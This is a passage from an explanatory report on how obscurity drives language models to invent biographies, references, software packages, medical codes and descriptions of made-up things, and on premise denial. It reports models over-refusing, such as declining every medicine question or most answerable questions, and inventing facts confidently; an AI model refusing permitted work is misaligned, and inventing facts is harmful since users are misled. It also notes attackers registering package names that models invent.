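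Li and Shi had two other models judge a sample of 538 replies. The order of the groups stayed the same, but GPT-5.1 was much stricter.

| Group | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold medallists | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Working researchers | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Named methods | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

Li and Shi argue that a stricter judge lowers all the scores about equally, so the gaps between groups remain meaningful. Their figures only partly support this, because the gap between medallists and researchers was 0.30 with Gemini as the judge and 0.15 with GPT-5.1. The ranking of the groups is more reliable than the size of the gaps.

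### Refusals and fluent inventions

A refusal and an invented biography both score zero on NameRank, so a low score does not by itself show that models made things up. Li and Shi found that some models often replied "unknown", while others always wrote a confident biography. A later section covers formal complaints that arose from false biographies of private people.

Across the whole set, models refused more often in the groups they recognised least. But 43,831 of the 128,349 replies that weren't refusals (34%) contained no fact that the judge credited. Some of these were vague rather than false. A reply needed only one true fact to pass, so replies that passed could also contain inventions.

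The clearest breakdown by popularity is from Li and Shi, who divided 258 news events from 2021 to 2023 into ten groups by Wikipedia page views in the first year. The table shows five of the groups. The last column is 100% minus the percentages of recognised and declined replies.

| Typical first-year page views | Recognised | Declined | Answered without a creditable fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 61% | 12% | 27% |
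| 17,000 | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| 68,000 | 77% | 6% | 17% |
| 480,000 | 92% | 1% | 7% |
| 3.3 million | 95% | 1% | 4% |

As events became less popular, models declined to answer more often, but they also gave more empty or false answers. Among attempted answers, the share without a creditable fact rose from 4% for the most popular events to 31% for the least popular. Every event had its own Wikipedia article, so the table can't show whether such answers would become rarer again for more obscure events.

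Invented biographies are hard to detect because they resemble real ones. Li and Shi used a standard measure to score how close replies were in meaning to the reference answers. Replies that showed recognition averaged 0.88 and other attempts averaged 0.80, but the scores overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate the two groups. A made-up account of a computer scientist still mentions algorithms, universities and conferences. *KGHaluBench* relies mainly on the same kind of similarity to decide whether an overview matches its subject, so some of its "matching" overviews may be inventions about the right sort of person.

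### Why accomplished people can be obscure

Citations only weakly predicted which researchers the models knew. Citations alone explained about 22% of the variation in recognition, and citations and the h-index together explained about 28%, less than the 35% in Li's earlier test. The average NameRank rose from 0.18 for the tenth of researchers with the lowest h-index to 0.60 for the tenth with the highest. Page views correlated with recognition at only 0.05 among researchers, most of whom had no Wikipedia article, compared with over 0.8 among actors and athletes.

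Li and Shi attribute much of the remaining variation to whether a person's name is attached to a distinctively named thing that people write about. In seven of ten pairs, the models recognized a tool or company better than its creator. Tianshou, a software library for machine learning, scored 0.78, and its creator Jiayi Weng scored 0.22. People often write about the library without naming Weng. Naming the tool or company in prompts about its creator didn't help, with scores changing by an average of −0.01 across eleven pairs.

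Among medallists in a single contest, the medal seemed to matter less than what they did later. Li and Shi looked up all 103 medallists from China's 2009 national informatics olympiad. Gold medallists averaged 0.10, compared with 0.03 for silver and 0.02 for bronze, but those just above and just below the gold threshold did not differ significantly. That comparison included only about ten people on each side, so it could have missed a small effect of the medal. The best-known medallist, at 0.39, had become a professor at Stanford.

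Being named in a famous document also did little to help models recognise most people. Models whose training data ended after the GPT-5 system card came out recognised its listed authors no more often than models trained on older data (0.04 against 0.05). Li and Shi can't confirm that the newer models' training text included the document. Even if it did, a name in a long list of contributors gives a model almost nothing to learn about that person, and a single mention would be weak support for any fact.

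Having many users isn't enough either. The website tuixue.online, which tracked available appointments for US visas, had a peak audience of nearly a million and scored 0.39. The course-review site icourse.club scored 0.14. Li and Shi think that users recommended these sites by describing what the sites did, and seldom wrote the sites' names in text that models could learn from. Two sites are too few to establish this, and both served mainly Chinese speakers, whose writing may be scarcer in the training text. But Hackergame, the Chinese student contest from the first section, scored higher than either. It has a distinctive name, and its organisers and players have documented it publicly on GitHub.

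## Requests for references, software packages and codes

In the tests described so far, the user named a person, place or thing and the model supplied facts about it. When a user asks for ten papers on a topic, or for a program that needs a software package, the model supplies the names, and researchers can check whether each one exists in a public index. They rank these requests by how obscure the topic is. Broad topics have an advantage because the model can list the ten papers it can cite most reliably, whereas a very narrow topic may have few papers to choose from.

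### Ten references on a topic

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics were in six groups of four, each ordered from broad to narrow. One group was education, girls' education, school dropout, and school dropout prevention in rural areas. They estimated each topic's popularity by counting the works in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly publications, whose titles or abstracts matched the topic. The counts ranged from 8.6 million for energy to 32 for rural dropout prevention.

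The prompt called for only the list, which left the models little room to decline. They produced 8,913 of the 9,120 references requested, or about 98%, so a low score on a narrow topic is nearly always due to bad references rather than missing ones.

An automated service called SourceVerify looked up each reference in OpenAlex, Google Scholar, Google Books and the registries of digital object identifiers (DOIs), the permanent codes that publishers give to articles. It compared five fields, weighting the title and DOI at 25% each, the authors at 20%, and the year and venue at 15% each. A match counts as +1, a contradiction as −1, and a field it could not confirm as 0, with partial credit for partial matches. The authenticity score is the weighted average of the fields that the reference includes, or zero if that average is negative. A real paper with a wrong DOI and everything else right therefore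 scores 0.5, but it would score 1 if the reference had no DOI.

Another model, Kimi K2, then rated each reference as relevant to the topic (1), partly relevant (0.5) or irrelevant (0). The quality score is authenticity multiplied by relevance. A score of 0.5 could come from ten real papers with wrong DOIs or from five perfect references and five invented ones, so subtracting quality from 1 does not give a fabrication rate.

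Matthew Smith, the lead author, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in its success. To limit the conflict of interest, his four co-authors ran the comparison with human judgement and left out his ratings. SourceVerify matched 94.4% of the human ratings and never accepted a reference that people had judged to be fake. All 17 disagreements were real papers it failed to confirm, about one in nine of the real papers in the sample. These misses make the models look slightly worse than they were. If the service misses papers on obscure topics more often, it also exaggerates the effect of obscurity.

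### Signal and noise

Smith and colleagues attribute the effect of obscurity to interference between stored facts. A network represents each fact as a direction in a space with a limited number of dimensions, *N*. At most *N* directions can be at right angles to one another, and a model learns far more facts than that, so their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. When the model looks up one fact, it also picks up a little of many others as noise. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√*N*, which is 0.01 with 10,000 dimensions and 0.005 with 40,000.

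The more often a fact appears in training, the stronger its signal, and the model recalls the fact if the signal exceeds the noise. Larger models have less noise, so they can recall facts with weaker signals. In the storage argument from the theory section, the model drops a rare fact for lack of room, whereas here the fact is present but its signal is too weak for the model to retrieve it.

To get from single facts to whole topics, Smith and colleagues assume that the frequencies of facts within a topic follow Zipf's law. They also assume that power laws connect a fact's frequency to its signal, a model's size to its number of usable dimensions, and a topic's number of published works to the frequency of its facts. Under a power law, doubling one quantity always multiplies the other by the same factor. It follows that the share of a topic's facts above the noise is also a power law in model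 size and topic size, so its logarithm is a weighted sum of their logarithms. A sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns that sum into a score between 0 and 1:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

*P* is the number of parameters in billions, and *S* is the number of OpenAlex works on the topic. Entering 70 billion as 70,000,000,000 instead of 70 would give a score of almost exactly 1 even for the rarest topic. The three constants come from fitting the formula to 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. This table works through the formula for a model with 70 billion parameters.

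| | Climate change (S ≈ 1.2 million) | Rural dropout prevention (S = 32) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.48 × log₁₀ 70 | 2.73 | 2.73 |
| 0.46 × log₁₀ S | 2.80 | 0.69 |
| Constant | −5.19 | −5.19 |
| Sum (z) | 0.34 | −1.77 |
| Predicted quality | 0.58 | 0.15 |

By the same formula, a model of this size reaches a quality of 0.5 only on topics with more than about 220,000 works, and 15 of the 24 topics have fewer. Having ten times as many works on a topic raises the score about as much as doubling the size of the model. A model would have to be about 27 times larger to do as well on rural dropout prevention as this one does on climate change.

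Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching a quality of 0.90 on rural dropout prevention would take about 50 trillion parameters. Their printed constants give about 33 trillion, and rounding could raise that only to about 35 trillion. Neither figure is very reliable, because both are at least 80 times the size of the largest model in the fit, and changing the constant 1.48 by its standard error of 0.09 while keeping the other constants fixed gives anywhere from 18 to 65 trillion.

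### How well the formula holds

The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality (R² = 0.599). Model size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points. Much of the rest comes from differences between models of the same size. For example, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.61 across the topics, while Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.45. Smith and colleagues chose the sigmoid because it keeps scores between 0 and 1. They present the data as consistent with their account, not as proof of it. The fit is good evidence that size and topic frequency both matter, but many other explanations would predict a similar curve.

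Quality rose with topic frequency in 37 of the 38 models, with a median rank correlation of 0.55. The correlation over all 24 topics was only 0.02 in the best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. That model scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout prevention, but the gap between those two topics does not reflect a trend across all 24.

The topic counts also mix how often a topic is mentioned in the training text with how many correct answers there are, since both rise with the number of works on the topic. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't separate the two. Only 32 works in OpenAlex matched rural dropout prevention, so ten references that fit the topic exactly would be almost a third of them. A model could score badly on this topic even if it remembered each paper as well as it remembers papers on climate change.

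Citation counts offer a more direct test because they concern individual papers. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The same trend held across ten models from four families, as the signal-to-noise account predicts if highly cited papers have the strongest signals.

### What small models write instead

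SourceVerify fully confirmed 72% of the references that Llama 3.1 405B produced and could not verify 13% at all. For the 8-billion-parameter version, it fully confirmed 30% and could not verify 42%. The unverified share is the closest thing in the study to a fabrication rate, since people judged 97% of a sample of unverified references not to be real. The remaining references were to real papers but had some details wrong.

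The smallest models hardly tailored their answers to the topic. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years. Qwen3 8B gave 236 references with only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics. These models had learned what a reference looks like and which surnames are common, but little about who wrote what. Zucchet and colleagues' small models went through a similar stage in training.

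### Invented citations in literature reviews

*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) examined the citations in short papers that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote on 42 topics. It found that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were to works that didn't exist.

*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) compared three mental disorders that differ in how much people have written about them. GPT-4o wrote two literature reviews about each disorder, a general overview and a specialised review of digital treatments. The researchers searched for every citation in several databases and, where necessary, in the journal issue itself. The table combines the two reviews, and its last column covers only citations that included a DOI and referred to real works.

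| Disorder | Citations | Invented | Wrong DOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 68 | 6% | 27% |
| Binge eating disorder | 60 | 28% | 34% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 48 | 29% | 65% |

GPT-4o invented far fewer citations for depression, the best known of the three disorders. Asking for a specialised review instead of a general one had a less consistent effect. For binge eating disorder, 46% of the citations in the specialised review were invented, compared with 17% in the general one, but for body dysmorphic disorder the specialised review had the lower rate (24%, compared with 32%). GPT-4o also supplied only 17 citations for the specialised review of body dysmorphic disorder, although the prompt asked for at least 20. Percentages of invented citations don't capture this mild form of abstention.

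All six reviews contained at least one invented citation, so the fabrication rate per reply was 100% for every disorder. Six replies is a very small sample. Linardon and colleagues treated the 176 citations as independent in their significance tests, but citations in the same reply may share a cause, such as an early error in the text.

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl and colleagues (2024) reported a similar pattern in American case law. Models invented more about cases from district courts, the lowest level of the federal system, than about Supreme Court cases. Their questions named the case, so the result is weaker evidence of what happens when a model has to come up with the case itself.

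### Rarely used programming commands

Researchers can measure frequency more closely for software, because anyone can search The Stack v2, a large collection of public code. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) built a test called CloudAPIBench from the commands that programs use to control Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Each of its 622 tasks is an unfinished Python program with a comment describing the next step, and the model has to write the command. The researchers counted how often each command's name occurs in relevant files in The Stack v2. The model's command passed if it existed and had an acceptable set of arguments, the settings passed along with a command.

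| Model | Passed, over 100 occurrences | Passed, 11–100 | Passed, 0–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 84% | 37% | 12% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 89% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 79% | 39% |

The StarCoder2 models were trained on The Stack v2 itself, so for them the counts measure pretraining frequency directly. Jain and colleagues also balanced the number of arguments that commands require within each frequency band, so it is less likely that rare commands did worse merely because they were more complicated.

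When GPT-4o failed on the rarest commands, it called a command that doesn't exist in 53% of cases, used the right command with the wrong arguments in 34%, and used a real command that did something else in 13%. It therefore invented a command in about 33% of all tasks involving those commands. Declining wasn't a practical option, since the instructions required a command and nothing else.

The invented names often make sense. In response to a request in a comment for the "latest upgrade details" of a deployment, CodeGemma-7B, a Google model, wrote `get_latest_upgrade_details`. The real command is `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. Developers name commands after what the commands do, so a model can build a plausible name from the request even if it has never seen the real one.

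Documentation helped with rare commands but could interfere with common ones. When Jain and colleagues gave StarCoder2-3B one page of documentation, which was the right page only half the time, its pass rate on common commands fell from 84% to 67%. To avoid this, they looked up documentation only when the model named a command missing from the index or had low confidence in its answer, which raised GPT-4o's overall pass rate by 8.2 percentage points. Mallen and colleagues had earlier found the same interference with Wikipedia paragraphs and used a similar remedy.

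### Invented software packages

A package is a bundle of reusable code that programmers download from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to invent and wait for programmers to install it.

In an experiment on models from 2023 and 2024, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and each invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages it named. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, was no worse than the others.

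The choice of denominator changes which model looks best. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate as a share of packages named (5.0%) but the lowest as a share of all replies (2.2%), because it declined or returned no usable code for 32% of the prompts.

These results are weak evidence about obscurity. Some prompts were popular questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and others came from descriptions of the most downloaded packages, so few tasks call for an obscure package. The closest comparison by obscurity is between prompts about what was popular in 2023 and prompts about what was popular earlier. All five models invented more packages for the 2023 prompts. On the Stack Overflow questions, the combined rates were 3.1% for 2023 and 2.3% for earlier years. The difference may arise because newer packages have had less time to accumulate tutorials and forum answers. A complete lack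 of text about them is unlikely to be the reason, since the models' training text almost certainly extends past 2023.

Some invented package names probably come from errors that are common in the training text rather than from the rarity of a fact. All five models invented the same 104 names. Churilov suggests that many tutorials refer to a package by an informal name, which then appears in every model developer's training text.

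### How the checking rule changes the count

How a study checks whether a package exists can change its measured rate of invention considerably. Python programs don't always import a package by its registered name. For example, `yaml` comes from a package called PyYAML. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted such imports as inventions, and correcting this and smaller errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Python also comes with a standard library of modules that need no package. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the average rate for Python was 24.7% with these modules excluded and 32.3% with them counted as inventions.

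The same problem makes it hard to interpret the results for Rust, a less widely used language in which packages are called crates. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, found that 22% of the crates named by six models did not exist. If obscurity drives invention, we would expect a higher rate for a less popular language. But model size made no difference. Qwen2.5-Coder invented 20.4% of the crates it named with half a billion parameters and 20.1% with 32 billion. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models saw too little Rust in training for extra parameters to help.

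Counting errors are another possible explanation. About 45% of the supposed inventions were the names of real modules, such as `thread`, that the code appeared to treat as crates. Correct Rust code can refer to `thread` in the same way after importing it from the standard library, so some of these uses may be correct. Five of the ten most common inventions were real Rust names with a stray "t" in front, such as `trefcell` and `thashset`. These look like tab characters that the extraction program misread as letters. If such counting errors make up much of the 22%, the rate would stay roughly constant across models, and the lack of an effect of model size would be weak evidence about what models know.

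### Medical codes, where frequency hardly mattered

The strongest evidence against a general link between obscurity and invention comes from *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 read hospital discharge summaries and had to give the SNOMED CT code for each marked medical term. Between 14% and 19% of the codes they gave did not exist in the current US edition. The correlation between a concept's frequency in hospital notes and the share of invented codes was −0.04. The sample was large enough for even this tiny correlation to be statistically significant, so a strong link with frequency in hospital notes is very unlikely.

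The models were no more likely to invent a code for a misspelling or a one-off abbreviation than for common wording. They most often invented codes for abbreviations from routine blood tests, such as MCV (the average volume of a red blood cell), which are common in hospital notes. They did slightly worse on more specialised concepts, but the correlation was only 0.09.

The way the study measured frequency probably explains part of this. Doctors write "MCV" in their notes but not its SNOMED CT code. A model can learn the code only from text that contains both, and the amount of such text may have little to do with how often doctors use the term. GPT-5.2 often answered with codes from LOINC, a separate catalogue of laboratory tests. Perhaps blood tests appear online with LOINC codes more often than with SNOMED CT codes, and the model gave the more common association instead of the right one.

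The study's use of Pearson's correlation may also hide some of the effect. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, but most of the studies in this report find that errors change with the logarithm of frequency. If the frequencies of the 3,845 concepts in the test set followed Zipf's law exactly, a perfect relationship with the logarithm would give a correlation of only about −0.38 on the raw counts. Scaling up the observed correlation accordingly gives about −0.10, which is still weak.

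Codes may also behave differently from names because a model can't work out a code from the medical term. It can build a plausible package name from the task, and it can guess that a paper on malaria nets appeared in a malaria journal, but it has to recall a code digit by digit. One wrong digit usually produces a code that doesn't exist, whereas a reference with one wrong digit in its year still counts as real in most studies. Models could therefore often get codes wrong even for common concepts, which would make the gap between common and rare concepts smaller.

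The invented codes look more like damaged copies of real ones than like random numbers. The last digit of a SNOMED CT code is a check digit, calculated from the others to expose typing errors. Random digits would pass the check about one time in ten. According to the study's conclusion, roughly one-third of the nonexistent codes break the format rules, but its tables imply that at least 96% do in every test without retrieval, mostly because of wrong check digits. We would expect such a high failure rate if the models reproduced most of a real code and got a digit wrong, since the check catches every single-digit error.

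Errors in numeric codes can depend on obscurity, however. In the real citations in Linardon and colleagues' reviews, GPT-4o got the DOI wrong more often than any other part (38%, compared with 15% for the list of authors). DOI errors rose from 27% for depression to 65% for body dysmorphic disorder. The sample is small, but the pattern is plausible because a DOI usually appears next to the paper it identifies, so a model has more chances to learn the DOIs of papers that are cited more often. Counting how often each SNOMED CT code appears beside its term in an open training corpus would show whether the same holds for medical codes.

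## Tests with names of things that do not exist

A name researchers have just made up is the extreme case of obscurity, since it should appear nowhere in a model's training text. Any description of a person or thing with that name is invented, so Li and Shi could use fictional people to measure guessing on NameRank.

Suitable names are hard to find. A strange name, such as "entermolecule chemistry" from *PhantomBench*, may be recognisable as fake from its wording alone, so a model can reject it without detecting any gap in its knowledge. But a more natural name is more likely to be in use already. A web search will catch many names that are taken, but it is least reliable for small shops and little-known products, which may have no web page.

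### How HalluLens makes and checks its names

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, made names in two ways. For animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, they recombined words from real names and kept the combinations that were missing from a reference database, such as "Penapis lusitanica" for an animal. They made 2,000 names of each kind and did not search the web for them. The database for living things has about 145,000 records and the one for medicines about 250,000. Biologists have named far more than 145,000 species, so a few of these names could belong to real organisms, although a random pairing will seldom match one.

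Bang and colleagues used language models to invent names for businesses, events and products. Models often identified names they had produced as nonexistent, so two models proposed names and a third combined them. Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo took turns in these roles. The researchers then looked up every name with the Brave search engine and kept those it didn't find. Each of three rounds produced 300 businesses, 300 events and 50 products, including a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse and a printer brand called JetPrintIMIO.

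The requests came in ten wordings, such as "Can you describe the printer from the JetPrintIMIO brand?" This wording assumes that the brand exists, which probably raises the false acceptance rate, as similar wording did in *PhantomBench*. Llama 3.1 70B classified whether each reply treated the thing as real, and it agreed with human judges on about 95% of 440 sampled replies.

### Which names models accept

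The table gives the false acceptance rates of seven of the 13 models tested.

| Model | Medicines | Animals | Plants | Bacteria | Businesses, events and products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 9% | 11% | 14% | 12% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42% | 68% | 74% | 84% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 21% | 19% | 71% | 81% | 11% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 11% | 62% | 76% | 94% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 68% | 82% | 91% | 19% |
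| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 78% | 76% | 90% | 21% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96% | 74% | 96% | 98% | 76% |

All 13 models accepted a smaller share of the businesses, events and products than of the recombined names. This may be because a recombined Latin name contains real information. A model that recognises the genus can identify the sort of organism, and thousands of real species have almost nothing written about them, so an unfamiliar name gives little reason to doubt that the species exists. But Bang and colleagues also made and checked the two sets of names differently, so the type of thing named may not fully explain the gap.

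Gemma scored 0% for medicines because it declined to give information about any medicine, real or not, so the score doesn't show that it could spot fake drugs. The scoring also treats a brief invention the same as a full page of invented facts. One Claude model's answer counted as an invention even though it said only that "Koponeniella brandegeei" was a flowering plant native to Mexico and that it could not confidently give any more facts.

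Size alone doesn't explain the differences between models. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the 70-billion-parameter model accepted 41% of the recombined names, more than the 8-billion version (20%) or the 405-billion one (11%). Llama 3.3 70B, a later model of the same size, accepted 67%. Differences in post-training are a likely cause.

Bang and colleagues also compared invented businesses and events in places of differing obscurity, which they measured by how often a place's name appears in books. According to their appendix, models most often accepted the inventions as real when the place's name appeared with middling frequency. They suggest that a model has enough information about a famous place to detect something that doesn't belong there, and can detect that it has little information about an obscure one. This result resembles the mid-range peak that some models showed on real questions.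 It supports that pattern only tentatively, because one sentence in the paper's main text reports the opposite, although the explanation beside it fits a peak.

### Invented tests, signs and diseases

Each request in *HalluLens* is entirely about a made-up thing. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) instead hid one invented laboratory test, clinical sign or condition in each of the 300 short patient histories they wrote for *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, and had physicians check the histories. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* quotes two of the inventions, a test for "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign".

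Without a warning in the prompt, the six models elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases, with an average of 66%. Adding a warning designed to reduce hallucinations lowered the average to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Making the models always choose their most probable words had no significant effect. Every history contained an invented detail, so the experiment can't show whether the warning also made the models doubt real but rare tests.

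In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked each of five models 100 questions about orthodontics in May and June 2026. The newest model was Claude Opus 4.5. Forty-five of the questions contained something that doesn't exist, such as a fictitious bracket system listed among real ones. Allaf and Ozcan classified 98 of the 225 replies to these questions (44%) as describing a fabricated appliance or device. They counted invented treatment protocols and misattributed discoveries separately, so the share of replies with any invention may be higher.

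This figure comes from a crude rule that counted any reply with at least 500 characters and none of 36 hedging phrases. The rule could miss a hedged invention or include a long reply that flatly corrected the question. The study's headline rate of 89.8% is a poor guide to how models respond to made-up names, because it covers all 100 questions and comes mostly from citations that an automated search couldn't confirm.

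### What happens when an invented name reaches the web

Once someone publishes a made-up name, its frequency is no longer zero. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly linked to screen use. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The preprints acknowledged colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that the entire paper was made up.

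Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania a relatively rare condition by April 2024, and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Replies to direct questions like these are weak evidence that the fake text influenced the models, because the experiment by Omar and colleagues suggests that many models would describe a plausible disease even if nobody had ever written about it. A second invented disease, kept off the web, would have been a useful comparison.

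Some chatbots also brought up bixonimania when users had only described symptoms. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says this happened late in a conversation, after the chatbot had ruled out conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. These mentions are much better evidence, because a model is very unlikely to produce that exact name by chance.

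It is less clear how the name reached the chatbots. Osmanovic Thunström designed the hoax to enter Common Crawl, a web archive that developers use for pretraining. But a few months is a short time for new text to enter a training set and then a released model, and some chatbots search the web as they answer, so they may have found the name that way. The case therefore doesn't show that four documents are enough to teach a model a fact.

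Three researchers then spread the false information by citing the preprints in the journal *Cureus*, which made the disease look better established. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that the journal retracted their paper after the hoax came to light. The preprint server removed both preprints. Bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page about the hoax, so it can no longer be used to test how models respond to a name with no mentions. *HalluLens* avoids this problem by generating new names for each evaluation.

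### Unfamiliar names and familiar fictions

Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, doesn't exist either, but it probably appears often in models' training data. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) separates being unreal from being unfamiliar by comparing statements about well-known fictional things with statements about newly made-up ones, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". One set of made-up names had the same letter patterns as the fictional names, which makes it less likely that odd spelling explains the results.

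They tested 21 open models on cities, medical treatments and word definitions. Each model first judged whether real statements, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", were true, false or neither. Dies and colleagues then placed 100 fictional or made-up statements before the question and asked again. Their measure was the retraction rate:

retraction rate = true statements the model stops calling true ÷ true statements it called true at first

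If a model accepted 200 true statements at first and only 90 of those the second time, its retraction rate would be 55%. The made-up statements generally caused more retractions than the fictional ones, with rates often above 50%. A weaker version of the pattern also appeared when the researchers changed which statements counted as true in a classifier that reads the models' internal activity.

This suggests that unfamiliarity disturbs a model's judgements more than unreality does. This may be partly because a hundred statements about cartoons and novels, unlike a hundred about unknown cities, show that the context is fiction, which a model can keep separate from real geography. The experiment is only indirect evidence about fabrication, because it didn't ask the models to describe anything.

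### Denying things that exist

A model could achieve a perfect false acceptance rate of 0% on *HalluLens* by replying "no such thing exists" to every unfamiliar name, but it would also deny the existence of real, obscure things, such as a small bookshop. Missing knowledge is enough to justify "I can't verify this". Saying "this doesn't exist" also requires assuming that the model would have information about the thing if it were real.

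A short calculation shows how much depends on that premise. Let *p* be the share of names users ask about that are real, and *r* the share of real things of that kind that the model recognises. If the model never recognises a made-up name, then

P(real, given that the model doesn't recognise it) = p(1 − r) ÷ [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

Suppose 90% of the names are real. If a model recognises 99.9% of real capital cities, an unfamiliar name presented as a capital has less than a 1% chance of being real, so denying that it exists is reasonable. If the model recognises only 5% of real bookshops, an unfamiliar bookshop still has an 89.5% chance of being real. The model recognises nothing newer than its training text, so for those names the chance stays at 90%.

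In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) measured how often models make this mistake about recent things, using the video game Minecraft, whose developers regularly add items. The test has 700 questions that the game's wiki could answer as of 31 March 2025, and 300 about things documented only later. One of those 300 asks how many points of protection copper horse armor gives (the answer is 4).

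With older wiki pages to consult, Gemma 4 31B replied that they didn't contain the answer, and that answering would require knowing whether copper horse armor existed. Qwen3 32B, also given older pages, replied that copper horse armor was "not a recognized item in the game" and so gave 0 points. Llama 3.3 70B, with no pages to consult, invented a figure of 8. Thakur and colleagues count only the first reply as a correct abstention. They call the second a premise denial and count it as an error even if it was true of an earlier version of the game, because the question didn't ask about one.

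They tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without thinking. When the models worked from memory, about 17% of replies to the 300 later questions were correct abstentions and 32% were premise denials. Most of the rest were attempted answers. A test that checked only whether the model avoided describing the item would have passed about half of the replies, and nearly two-thirds of those denied something real.

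Giving the models five passages from the older wiki raised correct abstentions to 56% and lowered denials to 14%. The table shows how often individual models abstained correctly.

| Model | From memory | With five passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2.3% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, thinking | 0.5% | 15.6% |

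Gemma 4 31B also helped to check the questions, which may have favoured it. Neither larger nor newer models were significantly better at abstaining when they lacked the answer. The Qwen3.5 models, from 2026, denied more often than they abstained, even when given the passages.

When the models could request up to two further rounds of passages, correct abstentions fell to 46%, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a new creature called the Sulfur Cube, then found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. When models worked from memory, thinking also significantly reduced correct abstentions in 8 of the 13 models where it could be switched on or off and increased them in none, mostly by turning admissions of ignorance into denials.

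An attempted answer in this test can be correct, unlike a description of something nonexistent. GPT-OSS 120B scored about 20% on the later questions from memory, although its training text predates all the new pages. Thakur and colleagues attribute this to the model guessing correctly from the game's general rules. A reminder in the prompt that the game might contain items newer than the model might have reduced the denials, but they didn't include one. The test also covers only one game, so its results may not apply to new laws or medicines.

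Models that are cautious about made-up names can also be too cautious about real ones. *HalluLens* includes a separate set of short, answerable questions based on Wikipedia articles. Llama 3.1 405B, which accepted made-up names least often, declined 57% of these questions. GPT-4o accepted far more made-up names but declined only 4% of the real questions and answered 53% correctly. Across the 13 models, those that accepted more made-up names tended to decline fewer real questions, with a calculated rank correlation of about −0.82.

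Training specifically for abstention had a similar drawback in the Minecraft test. Given five passages, the model Trust-Align 3B correctly abstained on 89% of the later questions, compared with 36% for the model it was trained from. But it attempted only 44% of the questions answerable from the older wiki.

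## Local businesses and private people: audits and reported cases

Researchers use made-up names to test how models respond when there is nothing to know. People more often ask about real businesses and people that little has been written about, such as a nearby restaurant, a small building firm or a neighbour. Researchers have measured how well models know restaurants and other places, but most of the evidence on private people and small companies comes from court papers, complaints and news reports.

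### Restaurants in five cities

For *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) asked five models for restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. Each prompt gave the neighbourhood's name and coordinates, a 5 km radius and a short description of an imaginary user. It requested ten names and no other text, so the models had no practical way to decline. The users differed in age, income, sex and whether they lived nearby, giving 320 combinations per neighbourhood.

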